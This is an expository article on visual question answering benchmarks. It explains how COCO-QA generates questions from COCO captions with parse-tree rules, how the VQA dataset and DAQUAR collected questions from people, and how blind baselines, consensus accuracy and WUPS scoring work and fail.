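# Visual question answering benchmarks made from image captions and by people: how each is built and what it measures

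## Two ways to build a test of answering questions about images

In visual question answering (VQA), an AI system receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language, and has to answer it. *Image Question Answering* (Ren, Kiros and Zemel, 2015) gives the example of a photograph of a cat at a window, with the question "Where is the gray cat sitting?" and the correct answer "window". It reports that two systems given both the photograph and the question answered "window", while a third given only the question answered "sink".

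In most older computer vision problems, the question is fixed in advance and only the image changes. A car detector, for example, looks for cars in every image. Wu, Teney and colleagues (2016) point out in their survey, *Visual Question Answering*, that what a visual question answering (VQA) system must look for isn't set until it receives a question. It may have to name an object, count cats, give a colour or judge whether the day is sunny. Kafle and Kanan (2016) list these and other sub-problems in another survey with the same main title, and see VQA's most immediate use as helping blind people find out what a picture shows.

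### The parts of a benchmark

Researchers compare systems on a benchmark, a fixed, shared set of images and questions. Each question has an answer key of one or more accepted answers, and a scoring rule turns a system's replies into a number, usually a percentage. The questions are divided into at least two groups: a training split, which developers use to adjust a system, and a test split, which they use to measure it on questions that are new to the system.

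COCO-QA, made by Ren and his co-authors, shows how little material such a test needs. The download on the University of Toronto's *Toronto COCO-QA Dataset* page is about two megabytes and contains a training folder and a test folder. Each folder holds four text files, which list the photographs' ID numbers, the questions, the one-word answers and a digit for each question's type (object, number, colour or location). The VQA dataset, which Agrawal, Lu and colleagues introduced the same year in *VQA* (2015), has a larger answer key, with answers from ten people for every question. A reply earns full marks if at least three of them gave it.

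Kafle and Kanan say that a good benchmark should be large enough to capture the variety of real questions and images, and that its scoring should be hard to game. If the answers follow a pattern that a system can exploit, a high score no longer means that the system can do the task.

### The same photographs, with captions

COCO-QA and the VQA dataset both take their photographs from COCO (Common Objects in Context). Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, describe gathering its 328,000 images, mainly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They wanted everyday scenes with several objects, but a search for "dog" tends to return pictures with a large dog in the centre. They found more cluttered scenes by searching for pairs such as "dog + car", and the results often contained many other objects too.

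Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, then hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, to write five independent captions for each image. The workers had to use at least eight words and leave out proper names and anything that might have happened before or after the scene. They also had to describe all the important parts of the scene and omit unimportant details, so each caption records what one person thought worth mentioning.

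Kafle and Kanan reproduce a street scene from COCO that shows how captions limit the questions that can be generated from them. Two of its captions are "A busy town sidewalk next to street parking and intersections" and "A woman jogging with a dog on a leash." For the VQA dataset, people asked about the same photograph which animal was in it, whether the setting was urban or suburban, and "What kind of shoes is the skater wearing?" The second caption would be enough to answer the question about the animal. Neither caption mentions a skater, so no rule could generate the question about the skater's shoes from those two captions.

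Chen and colleagues published the captions for COCO's 82,783 training images and 40,504 validation images, and kept the test captions private so that developers could not fit their systems to them. The two published portions add up to 123,287 photographs, which is exactly the number in COCO-QA. The VQA dataset covers the same 123,287 and adds 81,434 of COCO's test images, since people can write questions about a picture whether or not its captions are public. (It also has a part with 50,000 clip-art scenes, but most research uses only the photographs.)

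This overlap makes the two benchmarks useful to compare. If a system does well on one and badly on the other, the kind of picture is unlikely to be the reason, but the way the questions and answers were produced may be. The VQA dataset also has about three times as many training questions and a different scoring rule, either of which could contribute to the gap.

### Why anyone parsed captions

The first way to build such a test was to ask people to look at pictures and write questions about them. Malinowski and Fritz (2014) presented DAQUAR in *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes*. Kafle and Kanan call it the first major VQA dataset. It has 1,449 images of indoor scenes. Five people at the researchers' institute wrote 12,468 questions with answers, about nine per image. The answers had to be basic colours, numbers, objects, or sets of these.

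The writers kept returning to the same few things. "Table" and "chair" appear more than 400 times in the answers, and a system can exploit that repetition. Ren and colleagues tested a rule that ignores the image and uses only the type of question. On DAQUAR, it gives the answer "two" to every "how many" question, "white" to every question about colour and "table" to questions about objects. This rule scored 18.24% on the reduced version of the dataset, which has 37 kinds of object. Malinowski and Fritz's own system, which divided the image into labelled regions and translated the question into a logical form, had scored 12.73%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Ren and colleagues dropped the questions whose answers have more than one word, but these were only 1.7% of the total, too few to account for the gap.

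A model trained on DAQUAR's questions could guess even better. In *Ask Your Neurons*, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015) trained a neural network on the full dataset. It answered 19.43% of the test questions correctly when trained with the images and 17.15% when trained without them. On the reduced set, one variant did better without the images, 32.32% against 29.27%, but this is a difference of only nine answers out of 297. People who answered the questions without seeing the images got between 7% and 8% right, less than half the network's score on the full dataset. Common sense, which Malinowski and colleagues suggest many of the network's answers without images resemble, doesn't explain this gap, because people have it too. The network's advantage probably came mostly from learning which answers are common in DAQUAR, since it had trained on thousands of them and the people had not.

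When Ren and colleagues planned COCO-QA, they thought DAQUAR was too small for training large models and too easy to do well on by guessing the most common answer. They wanted many more questions, with the answers spread more evenly, and did not want to pay people to write them. COCO already had hundreds of thousands of captions that people had written while looking at photographs. A program can parse "A man is riding a horse", take out "horse" as the answer and form the question "What is the man riding?" With so many captions, Ren and colleagues could discard any sentence that the program handled badly and any answer that was becoming too common. They also expected the questions to keep some of the variety of human language and to concern things that are easy to notice, since the caption writers had noticed them.

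| | DAQUAR (2014) | COCO-QA (2015) | VQA dataset (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,449 indoor scenes | 123,287 COCO photographs | 204,721 COCO photographs |
| Questions | 12,468 | 117,684 | 614,163 |
| Origin of the questions | five people in one institute | rules applied to captions | paid online workers |
| Answer key | colours, numbers, objects, or sets of these | one word | answers from ten people |

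A third method, easy to confuse with caption parsing, fills question templates from labels attached to the objects in a scene, without using captions. In the synthetic part of DAQUAR, for example, "How many {object} are in {image_id}?" becomes "How many cabinets are in image1?" The questions in the later benchmarks CLEVR and GQA are also generated from structured descriptions of scenes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) describes both benchmarks.

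### Choosing from a list and writing text

Most systems in 2015 picked their answers from a list, and Agrawal and colleagues' model is typical. One neural network, already trained to recognise objects, turns the photograph into 4,096 numbers. A second network processes the question word by word and turns it into numbers too. The model brings both sets to the same length, multiplies them element by element, and passes the result to a classifier that gives a probability to each of 1,000 possible answers. The model returns the answer *a* in *A* for which *p*(*a* | *x*, *q*) is highest, where *x* is the image, *q* the question and *A* the list.

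The list consisted of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training and validation data, which covered 82.67% of all answers there. A model limited to this list could not give any other answer. On COCO-QA the same design excludes nothing, because the benchmark has only about 430 different answers, all single words. Ren and colleagues chose single-word answers partly because they turn answering into classification and can be marked by comparing two words.

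Some early systems generated their answers rather than choosing them from a fixed list. Malinowski and colleagues' network produced one word at a time, feeding each word back in until it produced an end marker. But about 90% of DAQUAR's answers are one word long, and the same network scored higher when they trained it to give a single word (19.43% against 17.49%). By 2016, choosing from a fixed list was more common. Of the 29 systems in a table by Wu and colleagues, 21 did this and 8 generated their answers.

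In the usual design of current vision-language models, described in *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026), an image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a further layer converts these into the form in which a language model receives words. The language model then processes the picture and question as one sequence and writes a reply piece by piece. Such a model can give answers that a fixed list would leave out, but its replies are harder to mark. If the key is "window", the reply "on the windowsill" fails an exact comparison. *SAW-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions and having a language model extract the chosen letter from the reply. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, a judge checks free-text replies against a written rubric.

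### Blind and image-only baselines

Researchers discovered the guessing on DAQUAR by running their systems without the images. A model that receives the question but not the image is called a blind baseline, or in some papers "language only", "question-only" or "blind LLM". It can use only the answer prior, *p*(*a* | *q*), which is how likely each answer is given the question alone. If a blind baseline scores 40% and the same model with images scores 50%, the images account for 10 of the 50 points.

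A blind baseline's score depends on whether the model was trained on the benchmark. Ren and colleagues trained theirs on the benchmark's questions and answers, so it could learn patterns in them. With current models, researchers often just remove the image and skip this training. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) measures how much the training matters. On VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, two benchmarks with questions built from templates, training the language model Qwen2-7B on the text of some test questions before testing it on others raised its blind score by 17.9 and 13.1 points, respectively. A model without this training can therefore get a low blind score even when the questions contain patterns that a trained model would find.

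Luck can also make a benchmark look easier than it is. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra blind, three times on each of its 522 tasks. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts. Many of the passes were on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the conductor. The blind model happened to be right when it said no and added that the conductor was too far away.

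An image-only baseline gives the model the image but not the question, or tells it only the question's type. Agrawal and colleagues gave their model no question. Ren and colleagues told theirs whether the answer should be an object, a number, a colour or a location. This makes a stronger baseline, since a model told that the answer is a colour has far fewer answers to choose from. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, uses a variant that removes the question but keeps any multiple-choice options. A high score there may come from the options and not from the image.

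Neither baseline can show which part of a picture a model used. Lan and colleagues tested seven models on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. Without the image, all seven fell to near chance, so they clearly do use the pictures. For questions whose correct answer was yes, the researchers also blacked out the object's pixels. One model, Qwen3-VL-32B, still answered yes 90% of the time, compared with 96% before. The object's outline and surroundings were apparently enough for it to answer without seeing the object itself.

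A system can answer correctly by recognizing the relevant object, by inferring the answer from the rest of the scene, by favoring answers that are common in the dataset, or by luck. The two benchmarks also differ in where their correct answers come from. COCO-QA takes each answer from a caption, which someone wrote without any question in mind, while the VQA dataset uses answers from several people who saw both the image and the question. The benchmarks therefore raise the problem of what a correct answer shows about a system, and how far that depends on the source of the questions and the answer key.

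## How a parsed caption becomes a question

A program generates COCO-QA's questions and answers from image captions, without using the photographs. Ren, Kiros and Zemel (2015) describe how the program works in *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering*, a later version of their paper.

### The steps

With the sentence "A man is riding a horse", the program does the following:

1. The Stanford parser, a tool for analysing the grammar of sentences, divides the caption into phrases and arranges them in a tree.
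2. If a conjunction such as "and" joins two complete sentences, the program separates them. This caption is a single sentence, so it stays whole.
3. The program changes "a" and "an" to "the", which gives "The man is riding the horse".
4. It searches the tree for a word that could be an answer and finds "horse".
5. It puts a question word in place of "the horse": "The man is riding what".
6. It moves "what" and the verb "is" to the front, and stores "horse" as the answer to "What is the man riding?"

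The caption's "a man" has to become "the man" in the question, because "What is a man riding?" could be about any man rather than the one in the photograph.

The tree for the caption looks like this:

```
S
   NP      a man
   VP
      V       is
      VP
         VBG     riding
         NP      a horse
```

After the last step it has become:

```
S
   WHNP    what
   S
      V       is
      NP      the man
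      VP
         V       (is)
         VP
            VBG     riding
            WHNP    (what)
```

S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase, VP for a verb phrase, V for a verb and VBG for a verb form ending in "-ing". WHNP stands for a question word that takes the place of a noun phrase. The brackets mark where "is" and "what" were before they moved.

Both trees follow a figure in Ren, Kiros and Zemel's *Supplementary Materials for "Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering"* (2015), with one label changed. The figure puts "riding" under a noun phrase, which looks like a mistake. If "riding a horse" were a noun phrase, one of the program's rules would stop "what" from moving out of it.

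The program needs the parse tree because word order alone doesn't show which words belong together. To turn "The man in the hat is riding a horse" into "What is the man in the hat riding?", the program has to move "is" past the whole phrase "the man in the hat". If it only swapped "is" with the word before it, it would get "The man in the is hat riding what".

Two variations are common. If the main verb is an ordinary one such as "hold", English needs a form of "do" before the subject, as in "What do two women hold with a picture on it?" (answer: "cake"). If the answer is the subject of the sentence, nothing has to move because the question word is already at the front, as in "What is sitting in a sink in the rest room?" (answer: "cat").

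### Two limits on moving the question word

Moving a question word to the front often produces nonsense, so Ren and colleagues restricted when the program may do it.

One restriction is the A-over-A principle, which comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. When a phrase is part of a larger phrase of the same category, a movement rule has to apply to the larger one. In the caption "A man is feeding a horse and a donkey", the noun phrase "a horse" is part of the longer noun phrase "a horse and a donkey". The principle stops the program from replacing "a horse" with a question word and moving it out of the longer phrase, which would produce "What is the man feeding and a donkey?"

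The same principle explains the word order of number questions. One COCO-QA question is "How many leftover donuts is the red bicycle holding?" (answer: "three"). The whole noun phrase "how many leftover donuts" has moved to the front. If "how many" had moved by itself, the question would have been "How many is the red bicycle holding leftover donuts?"

The program also never moves a question word out of a clause, a part of the sentence with its own verb. Without this restriction, it could turn "A man is watching a dog that is chasing a ball" into "What is the man watching the dog that is chasing?" The ball is inside the clause "that is chasing a ball", so the program doesn't generate a question about it.

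Both limits are stricter than English grammar. For example, "What does the sign say that the shop sells?" is grammatical even though "what" has moved out of a clause, but a program that follows the rule can't generate it. Ren and colleagues call their approach conservative, and they had enough captions to do without some questions.

### A rule for each type of question

Object, number and location questions use the same steps for splitting sentences and changing determiners, and differ mainly in how the program finds the answer word. Colour questions use a simpler procedure.

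| Type | Where the answer comes from | Example from COCO-QA | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | a noun outside any prepositional phrase | "What is the black and white cat wearing?" | hat |
| Number | a number in the caption | "How many uncooked doughnuts sit on the baking tray?" | six |
| Colour | a colour adjective attached to a noun | "What is the color of the tee-shirt?" | blue |
| Location | a noun in a phrase that starts with "in", unless it is clothing | "Where are the ripe bananas sitting?" | basket |

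For object questions, the program looks up each noun's category in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, so it can tell that a horse is an object and an afternoon is not. It ignores prepositional phrases, such as "on a beach" or "with a dog", which excludes many nouns. In the caption "A woman jogging with a dog on a leash", which Kafle and Kanan reproduce, the object rule can choose only "woman", because "dog" and "leash" are both in prepositional phrases. The other three rules find nothing to ask about, because the caption has no number, no colour and no phrase with "in".

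The program can make a number question only if the caption writer gave a number. Words like "several" or "a group of" don't supply one, and neither does "a", which the program has already changed to "the". A photograph of a single horse therefore gives no question with the answer "one" unless the caption writer wrote "one horse".

The colour rule finds a colour adjective and its noun, and puts the noun into the template "What is the color of the [object]". The rule doesn't have to reorder any words, so it is unlikely to produce bad grammar. But the template drops everything else in the caption that might identify the object. If a caption described a woman in a yellow coat beside a man in a black coat, the rule would produce "What is the color of the coat?" twice, with different answers. A black and white cat is also a problem, since the answer has to be a single word and either colour would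 be only half right.

Location questions use the same procedure as object questions, except that the program searches only prepositional phrases that start with "in". Ren and colleagues wanted the answers to be mostly places, scenes or large objects that contain smaller ones, so a filter excludes clothing. Without it, "a man in a suit" would lead to the question "Where is the man?" and the answer "suit". Because of the restriction to "in", the program can't ask where a cat on a sofa is. It may also accept "in front of a computer", which would give the answer "front" if the program applies the rule literally.

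### Questions outside the rules

All four rules require the answer to be a word in the caption, which rules out yes/no questions. If captions were simply reworded as yes/no questions, such as turning "A man is riding a horse" into "Is the man riding a horse?", every answer would be yes. Writing a question with the answer "no" would require information about what is absent from the picture. Captions rarely provide this, because a person who doesn't mention a dog may have left it out.

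A list of the objects in each photograph makes yes/no questions possible. Kafle, Yousefhussien and Kanan (2017), in *Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering*, used the outlines and labels that people had added to objects in COCO's images. Whenever an object covered more than 2,000 pixels, their program could generate a question about whether it was in the picture, with the answer "yes". It generated an equal number of questions about absent objects, with the answer "no". This produced more than a million yes/no questions, a type that COCO-QA lacks.

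The program can't produce a question whose answer is zero, for much the same reason. People seldom write "zero dogs" in a caption, and although they sometimes mention that something is missing, the number rule doesn't use this. One question in COCO-QA is "How many red velvet cup cakes with no frosting on a flowered plate?" The caption's writer evidently mentioned that there was no frosting, but the program took its answer, "three", from the number of cakes.

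Ren and colleagues' program cannot generate "why" questions, because it only handles one-word answers and the answer to "why" is usually a whole clause. Captions also seldom include reasons, especially as COCO's writers had to leave out what might have happened before or after the scene. The program also cannot generate "What is the man doing?", because none of its rules takes a verb as the answer. The object rule uses "what" instead of "who" even when the answer is a person.

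*Generating Natural Questions About an Image* (Mostafazadeh, Misra and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of what the COCO-QA rules exclude. It shows one COCO photograph with questions from three sources. The COCO-QA program produced "What is the man holding with a large chocolate-covered doughnut in it?" The VQA dataset has a question written by a person, "Is this a large doughnut?" Online workers who were asked for questions that might start a conversation wrote five, including "Why is the donut so large?" and "Where did you get that?" The COCO-QA rules could not have formed any of the six questions that people wrote.

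The five conversational questions are not a fair comparison, because Mostafazadeh and colleagues deliberately excluded questions that can be answered just by looking at the image, and COCO-QA contains only questions of that kind. The question from the VQA dataset is a fair comparison because it is about something plainly visible, but the program still could not have generated it, since the answer is "yes".

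### How the rules go wrong

COCO's caption writers had to use at least eight words, two more than in "A man is riding a horse," and the program has more trouble with longer sentences. The University of Toronto's download gives the photograph for each question but not the caption, so finding the cause of an error usually means guessing the caption from the question's wording.

Kafle and Kanan reproduce an especially bad example: "What does an intersection show on one side and two double-decker buses and ..." The answer is "building". The caption probably began "An intersection shows a building on one side and two double-decker buses and a third vehicle". A reader takes the building, the buses and the vehicle as a list of three things the intersection shows. On that reading, "a building" is part of a longer noun phrase, so under the A-over-A principle the program should not have moved it.

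The parser probably grouped the words differently, so that the building was "on" everything that followed: one side, two buses and a third vehicle. In that tree, "a building" is a separate phrase and can move freely. The error would then come from the first step, the parse, and the limit on movement couldn't correct it because the program applies the limit to whatever tree the parser produces.

The stray comma suggests that the program made another error by cutting the caption after "vehicle" and keeping the punctuation. Kafle and Kanan blame this kind of cutting for many of the bad questions. They say the program breaks long sentences into pieces and often handles clauses and unusual constructions badly. The program also failed to change the determiner, since the question has "an intersection" instead of "the intersection".

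The question about the doughnut has a milder fault, an "it" with no clear referent. One of the photograph's captions is "A man holding a box with a large chocolate covered donut", so "it" is almost certainly the box, which is also the missing answer. The phrase "with a large chocolate-covered doughnut in it" described the box, but the program took out the box and left the phrase behind, where it seems to describe how the man is holding something. The question about two women who hold something "with a picture on it" has the same fault. The parser probably attached the "with" phrase to the verb. If it had attached the phrase to the noun, the A-over-A principle would have kept the noun and its description together.

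Another item in Ren and colleagues' supplement is "What does the man rid while wearing a black wet suit?" (answer: "surfboard"). The caption must have had "rides". When the program added "does", it had to reduce the verb to its basic form, and it seems to have removed "-es" instead of just "-s". This error comes from the last step, and the parse may well have been correct. The question also shows a limit of the splitting step, which only separates complete sentences joined by a conjunction. "While wearing a black wet suit" isn't a complete sentence, so it stays in the question.

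Kafle and colleagues give an example with even more extra words: "What is in front of a computer looking at the screen as if browsing?" (answer: "cat"). The question is grammatical, but a person asking about the cat would be unlikely to phrase it this way. The extra words come from the caption, because the program replaced only the subject.

The malformed "how many" questions have a different cause. Many captions are not full sentences. "Three red velvet cup cakes with no frosting on a flowered plate", for example, is a single noun phrase. The program replaced "three" with "how many" and had no verb to move, so it produced "How many red velvet cup cakes with no frosting on a flowered plate?" Another question, "How many different types of carrying cases in various colors?" (answer: "four"), also lacks a verb. Adding "are there" would have repaired both, but Ren and colleagues don't describe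 a step that does this.

The question "How many double deckered busses parked near the green truck?" (answer: "three") is almost grammatical. In the caption, "parked" probably described standing buses, but in the question it reads as a past-tense verb, so the question seems to ask about something that happened earlier.

### How common the errors are

Nobody seems to have published a count of COCO-QA's malformed questions. Kafle and Kanan write that "a significant number" have grammatical errors and are nonsensical. Kafle and colleagues write "a significant portion", but Kafle and Kanan are two of that paper's three authors, so it is hardly independent confirmation. Mostafazadeh and colleagues say only that the questions are "not always coherent". The examples show that malformed questions exist, but not how common they are.

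The closest thing to a measurement of COCO-QA's errors is a check of its answers, not its grammar, in *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering* (2015). The paper presents a model that processes an image in several passes, and it reviews 100 of the model's mistakes on COCO-QA's test questions. In 5 cases the answer in the key was clearly wrong. For one picture of trains, for instance, the key had "cars". (This may be a caption's "train cars" cut down to one word, but that is a guess.) In another 31 cases the model's answer differed from the key but might be acceptable, such as "vase" where the key had "pot". The remaining 64 were the model's own errors.

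These figures are percentages of the mistakes, so the share of all questions with a wrong key should be lower. A simple model that Kafle and colleagues tested on COCO-QA got 60.8% right, which leaves about 39% wrong. If 5% of those mistakes were due to a wrong key, this would affect about 2% of the test questions, and doubtful answers would affect another 12%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only five cases out of 100, the two models are different, and a model can match a wrong key by accident, which hides the error. The check also doesn't cover badly worded questions with correct answers, like the one about the cup cakes.

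Human raters checked the output of a later program, described in Google Research's *Rewriting Image Captions for Visual Question Answering Data Creation*, and judged 87.3% of 800 question-answer pairs made from COCO captions to be valid. A neural generator produced those pairs, so the figure does not directly measure how well the parser rules work.

Bad grammar probably mattered less to the models of 2015 than it does to a human reader. One of Ren and colleagues' models added up the vectors for the words in a question, which ignored their order. It scored 55.9% on COCO-QA, while two models that processed the words in sequence scored 53.3% and 55.1%. A missing verb makes little difference to a model that ignores word order, but it would matter more to one that made full use of grammar. In the supplement, two models with access to the image both answered "three" to the question about the cup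 cakes, and one also got "surfboard" for the man who "rid" something. These few examples can't establish that malformed questions are no harder than others, and Ren and colleagues didn't score them separately.

### What the design was for

Ren and colleagues generated questions from captions rather than from the labels on objects in the images because they expected questions that keep a caption's wording to sound more human. Many do, such as "Where does the young boy secure himself?" (answer: "suitcase"), which no template would have produced. But the questions' odd phrases also come from the captions. For colour questions, about a sixth of the dataset, the program discards the caption's wording and uses a template.

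Because captions mention things that are easy to notice, Ren and colleagues expected that a model could answer the questions from a rough understanding of the image, without logical reasoning. It could focus on the most noticeable objects and how they are related, whereas a system for DAQUAR might have to search through every possible relation in a cluttered room.

They also say, plausibly, that people would find COCO-QA easier than DAQUAR, but they didn't test this. They report a human score of 60.3% on the reduced version of DAQUAR and none on COCO-QA. Their best combination of models scored much higher on COCO-QA (57.8%) than on DAQUAR (36.9%). Easier questions may partly explain this, but COCO-QA also gave the models far more training examples.

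The finished dataset has 78,736 training questions and 38,948 test questions, all with one-word answers. Kafle and colleagues mention that the test questions are about images from COCO's validation set, so the dataset seems to follow COCO's own split.

The program had more than 600,000 captions, but the dataset has only about one question for every five of them. There are fewer questions than photographs, so at least 5,603 photographs have no question. The rules account for only part of this loss, because Ren and colleagues also discarded questions whose answers were too rare or too common. They suggest several other collections of captioned images on which the program could be run, but the captions must be in English because the rules for moving words depend on English grammar.

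## How people write the questions and how answers are scored

A program that generates questions from captions can only produce questions whose answers are words in the caption. People can ask about anything in a photograph, so their questions depend heavily on the instructions they are given. Agrawal and colleagues did not want a dataset made up of questions like "What color is the cat?", which need little more than basic image recognition. In pilot studies, they asked workers for questions that a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot" would have trouble answering. They judged that the robot version produced the most interesting and varied questions, and used it for the whole VQA dataset.

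### Stumping the robot

Each photograph went through these steps:

1. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk sees the photograph and reads about a robot that can name every object, say where it is, and recognise colours, textures, facial expressions, poses and kinds of scene. The worker has to write a question that this robot probably can't answer but that any person looking at the picture easily could.
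2. A second worker gets the same task and also sees the first question, as one that the robot can already answer.
3. A third worker sees both earlier questions and writes another.
4. Ten workers answer each question while looking at the photograph. None of them wrote it.

The researchers threatened to reject questions that would fit many other scenes, that repeated a worker's earlier questions, or that people could answer without the picture.

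The instruction describes a robot that knows objects, colours and locations, so it could already answer most COCO-QA questions. Counting is the only one of COCO-QA's four question types missing from its listed skills. The instruction therefore favours questions about other things, such as purposes, judgements and background knowledge. To answer "Is this a vegetarian pizza?", for example, a person has to recognise the toppings and know which of them are meat.

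Workers only partly followed the instruction. About 9% of the questions begin with "what color", although the robot is supposed to know colours. Showing workers the earlier questions about a photograph could prevent repetition for that photograph but not across photographs, and Kafle and Kanan found the question "What color are the trees?" 73 times.

Agrawal and colleagues showed 10,000 of the questions to ten online workers each and asked whether answering took common sense. At least three of the ten said yes for 47% of the questions, and at least six for 18%. The workers also chose the youngest age group they thought could answer. They chose toddlers for 15% of the questions, children of five to eight for 40% and adults for only 5.5%. These are opinions, and the workers tested no children, but they fit the second half of the instruction, to write questions that people find easy.

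The instruction may also encourage questions with no correct answer, because one way to stump a robot that recognises everything in a picture is to ask for an opinion. One example from the dataset is "Would you like to fly in that?" People can answer it at once, and it follows the rule that questions must require the picture.

### Pointing workers at part of the picture

*Visual Genome* (2016) presents a larger dataset, with about 1.7 million questions on 108,249 images, and guides the writers differently. Some workers looked at a whole image and wrote eight questions with answers, using at least three different question words across them. Others wrote a question and answer about one marked region. Each region had to be larger than 5,000 pixels, and the description another worker had already written for it had to be longer than four words.

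Kafle and Kanan say the regions are meant to reduce repetition. People who can choose what to ask tend to ask similar things about the whole picture, such as "How many horses are there?" or "Is it sunny?", but a worker whose region contains a fire hydrant has to ask about the hydrant. *Visual Genome* gives another reason, reporting that the region questions were more factual and cheaper, at about twenty for the price of eight, though the free questions were more diverse. Both accounts can be true if regions spread the questions over more of the picture but make each question plainer. In one image that Kafle and Kanan reproduce, the free question is "What does the sky look like?" and the region question is "What color is the horse?"

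In Visual Genome, the person who writes a question also answers it. Three other workers then vote on whether the pair is correct, and it stays in the dataset if at least two approve. The vote is also meant to remove vague and subjective pairs. The VQA dataset has no such vote and relies on the ten answers to each question to show when the question is unclear.

### One word or ten answers

The answer scored as correct for a COCO-QA question, such as "horse", is a word that one person wrote in one caption. Ren and colleagues describe no step in which a person checks the word against the photograph or the program checks it against the other four captions. The word is usually true, since its writer was looking at the picture, but the writer had no reason to choose the word that most people would give as an answer.

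For the VQA dataset, Agrawal and colleagues had ten workers answer each question. They told the workers to answer with a brief phrase, to give the answer most other people would give, and to make their best guess if they didn't know something, such as a dog's breed. After each answer, the workers chose "no", "maybe" or "yes" to indicate whether they thought they had answered correctly.

The ten annotators often disagree. A question has 2.70 different answers on average, and Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, found that all ten gave the same answer to only 35% of the validation questions. Some answers differ only in wording, such as "happy" and "joyful", but others conflict. Kafle and Kanan found questions with both "left" and "right" among the answers.

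According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, before the scoring program compares a reply with the ten answers, it puts them all in lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes articles and most punctuation. "Two" then matches "2", and "a dog" matches "dog". The program doesn't adjust for plurals or synonyms, so "dogs" doesn't match "dog". Agrawal and colleagues considered measures that give credit for similar words, but decided against them because they often group "left" with "right".

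### The consensus rule

The mark for a reply depends on how many of the ten annotators gave the same answer:

accuracy = min(*n*/3, 1)

Here *n* is the number of annotators who gave that answer. Suppose eight annotators answered "yes" and two answered "no". A system that replies "yes" gets min(8/3, 1) = 1, which is full marks. A system that replies "no" gets min(2/3, 1) = 0.67, although eight of the ten annotators disagree with it.

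The official program is slightly stricter, because it leaves out each annotator in turn, applies the formula to the remaining nine answers, and averages the ten results. For the reply "no", two of the ten rounds leave out a person who said "no" and give 1/3, and the other eight give 2/3, so the average is 0.6.

| Annotators who gave the answer | Formula alone | Official program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 30% |
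| 2 | 67% | 60% |
| 3 | 100% | 90% |
| 4 or more | 100% | 100% |

Agrawal and colleagues average this way so that systems' scores are consistent with people's, since a person's answer can only be compared with the other nine answers.

The rule rewards guessing on yes/no questions. A system that always answers "yes" scores 71% on them, although "yes" is the majority answer to only about 58%. The other 13 points or so come from the rule, because it also gives credit for minority answers. If three people say "yes" and seven say "no", "yes" still earns 90%.

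Kafle and Kanan found that for more than 13% of the yes/no questions, at least four annotators answered "yes" and at least four answered "no", which means either answer earns full marks. Yes/no questions make up about 38% of the dataset, so this affects roughly one question in twenty.

Jolly and colleagues object that the consensus rule ignores the majority, and propose dividing the votes for a reply by the votes for the most common answer. If eight people answered "yes" and two answered "no", the reply "no" would earn 2/8, or 25%, instead of 60%. A standard model they trained scored 54.2% on the validation questions under the consensus rule and 52.3% under theirs.

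That is a small difference for such a large change in individual marks, probably because their rule is also more generous in one respect, giving full marks to the most common answer even if only two people chose it. A total score can therefore be similar under both rules even when the marks for particular kinds of question differ considerably.

### Part marks for similar words

COCO-QA accepts only one word per question, so its main measure is the share of answers that match that word exactly. Ren and colleagues also report the Wu-Palmer similarity score (WUPS), which Malinowski and Fritz introduced for DAQUAR so that a system answering "carton" instead of "box" would get some credit.

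The score uses WordNet, the database from which COCO-QA's program also takes its noun categories. WordNet arranges concepts in a tree, with general categories near the top and specific ones further down. The similarity of two words *a* and *b* is

WUP(*a*, *b*) = 2 × depth(*c*) / (depth(*a*) + depth(*b*))

where *c* is the most specific category that contains both, and depth is the distance from the top of the tree. If both words are at depth 10 and their shared category is at depth 9, the similarity is 18/20, or 0.9.

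Even unrelated things share some category, so their similarity is seldom close to zero. Malinowski and Fritz found that precise answers needed a similarity of around 0.9, so they multiplied any similarity below a chosen threshold by 0.1. "WUPS 0.9" uses a threshold of 0.9, while "WUPS 0.0" has no penalty. For single-word answers, a system's score is the average of the resulting similarities over all questions.

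| Pair of words | Similarity | Mark under WUPS 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| bald eagle, eagle | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| curtain, blinds | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| white, black | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| bald eagle, bird | 0.88 | 0.088 |
| stove, fire extinguisher | 0.82 | 0.082 |
| raven, writing desk | 0.40 | 0.040 |

These pairs come from Malinowski and Fritz and from Kafle and Kanan, who think 0.91 for "black" is far too high when the correct answer is "white". A worse problem is that this wrong answer scores far higher than "bird", which is true of a bald eagle but earns less than a tenth of a mark. About a sixth of COCO-QA's questions are about colour, so cases like "black" for "white" are not rare.

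WUPS 0.0 hardly separates good systems from bad ones. The rule that ignores the picture and gives the most common answer for each type of question gets only 7.3% of COCO-QA questions right but scores 74.1% on WUPS 0.0. On the reduced version of DAQUAR, one of Ren and colleagues' models that never saw the images scored 81.3% on WUPS 0.0, while people who saw them scored 79.0%. The people were far ahead on exact matches, with 60.3% against the model's 32.7%.

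Descriptions of the penalty also differ. Ren and colleagues write that a similarity below the threshold counts as zero, and so does *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering*, whereas Malinowski and Fritz multiply it by 0.1. If Ren and colleagues actually multiplied by 0.1, counting those answers as zero would lower the WUPS 0.9 score of their best combination of models (67.9%) by 2.4 points and that of the rule that ignores the picture (18.4%) by 6.2 points, as estimated from their published figures. WUPS scores from different papers can therefore be compared safely only if the papers used the same penalty.

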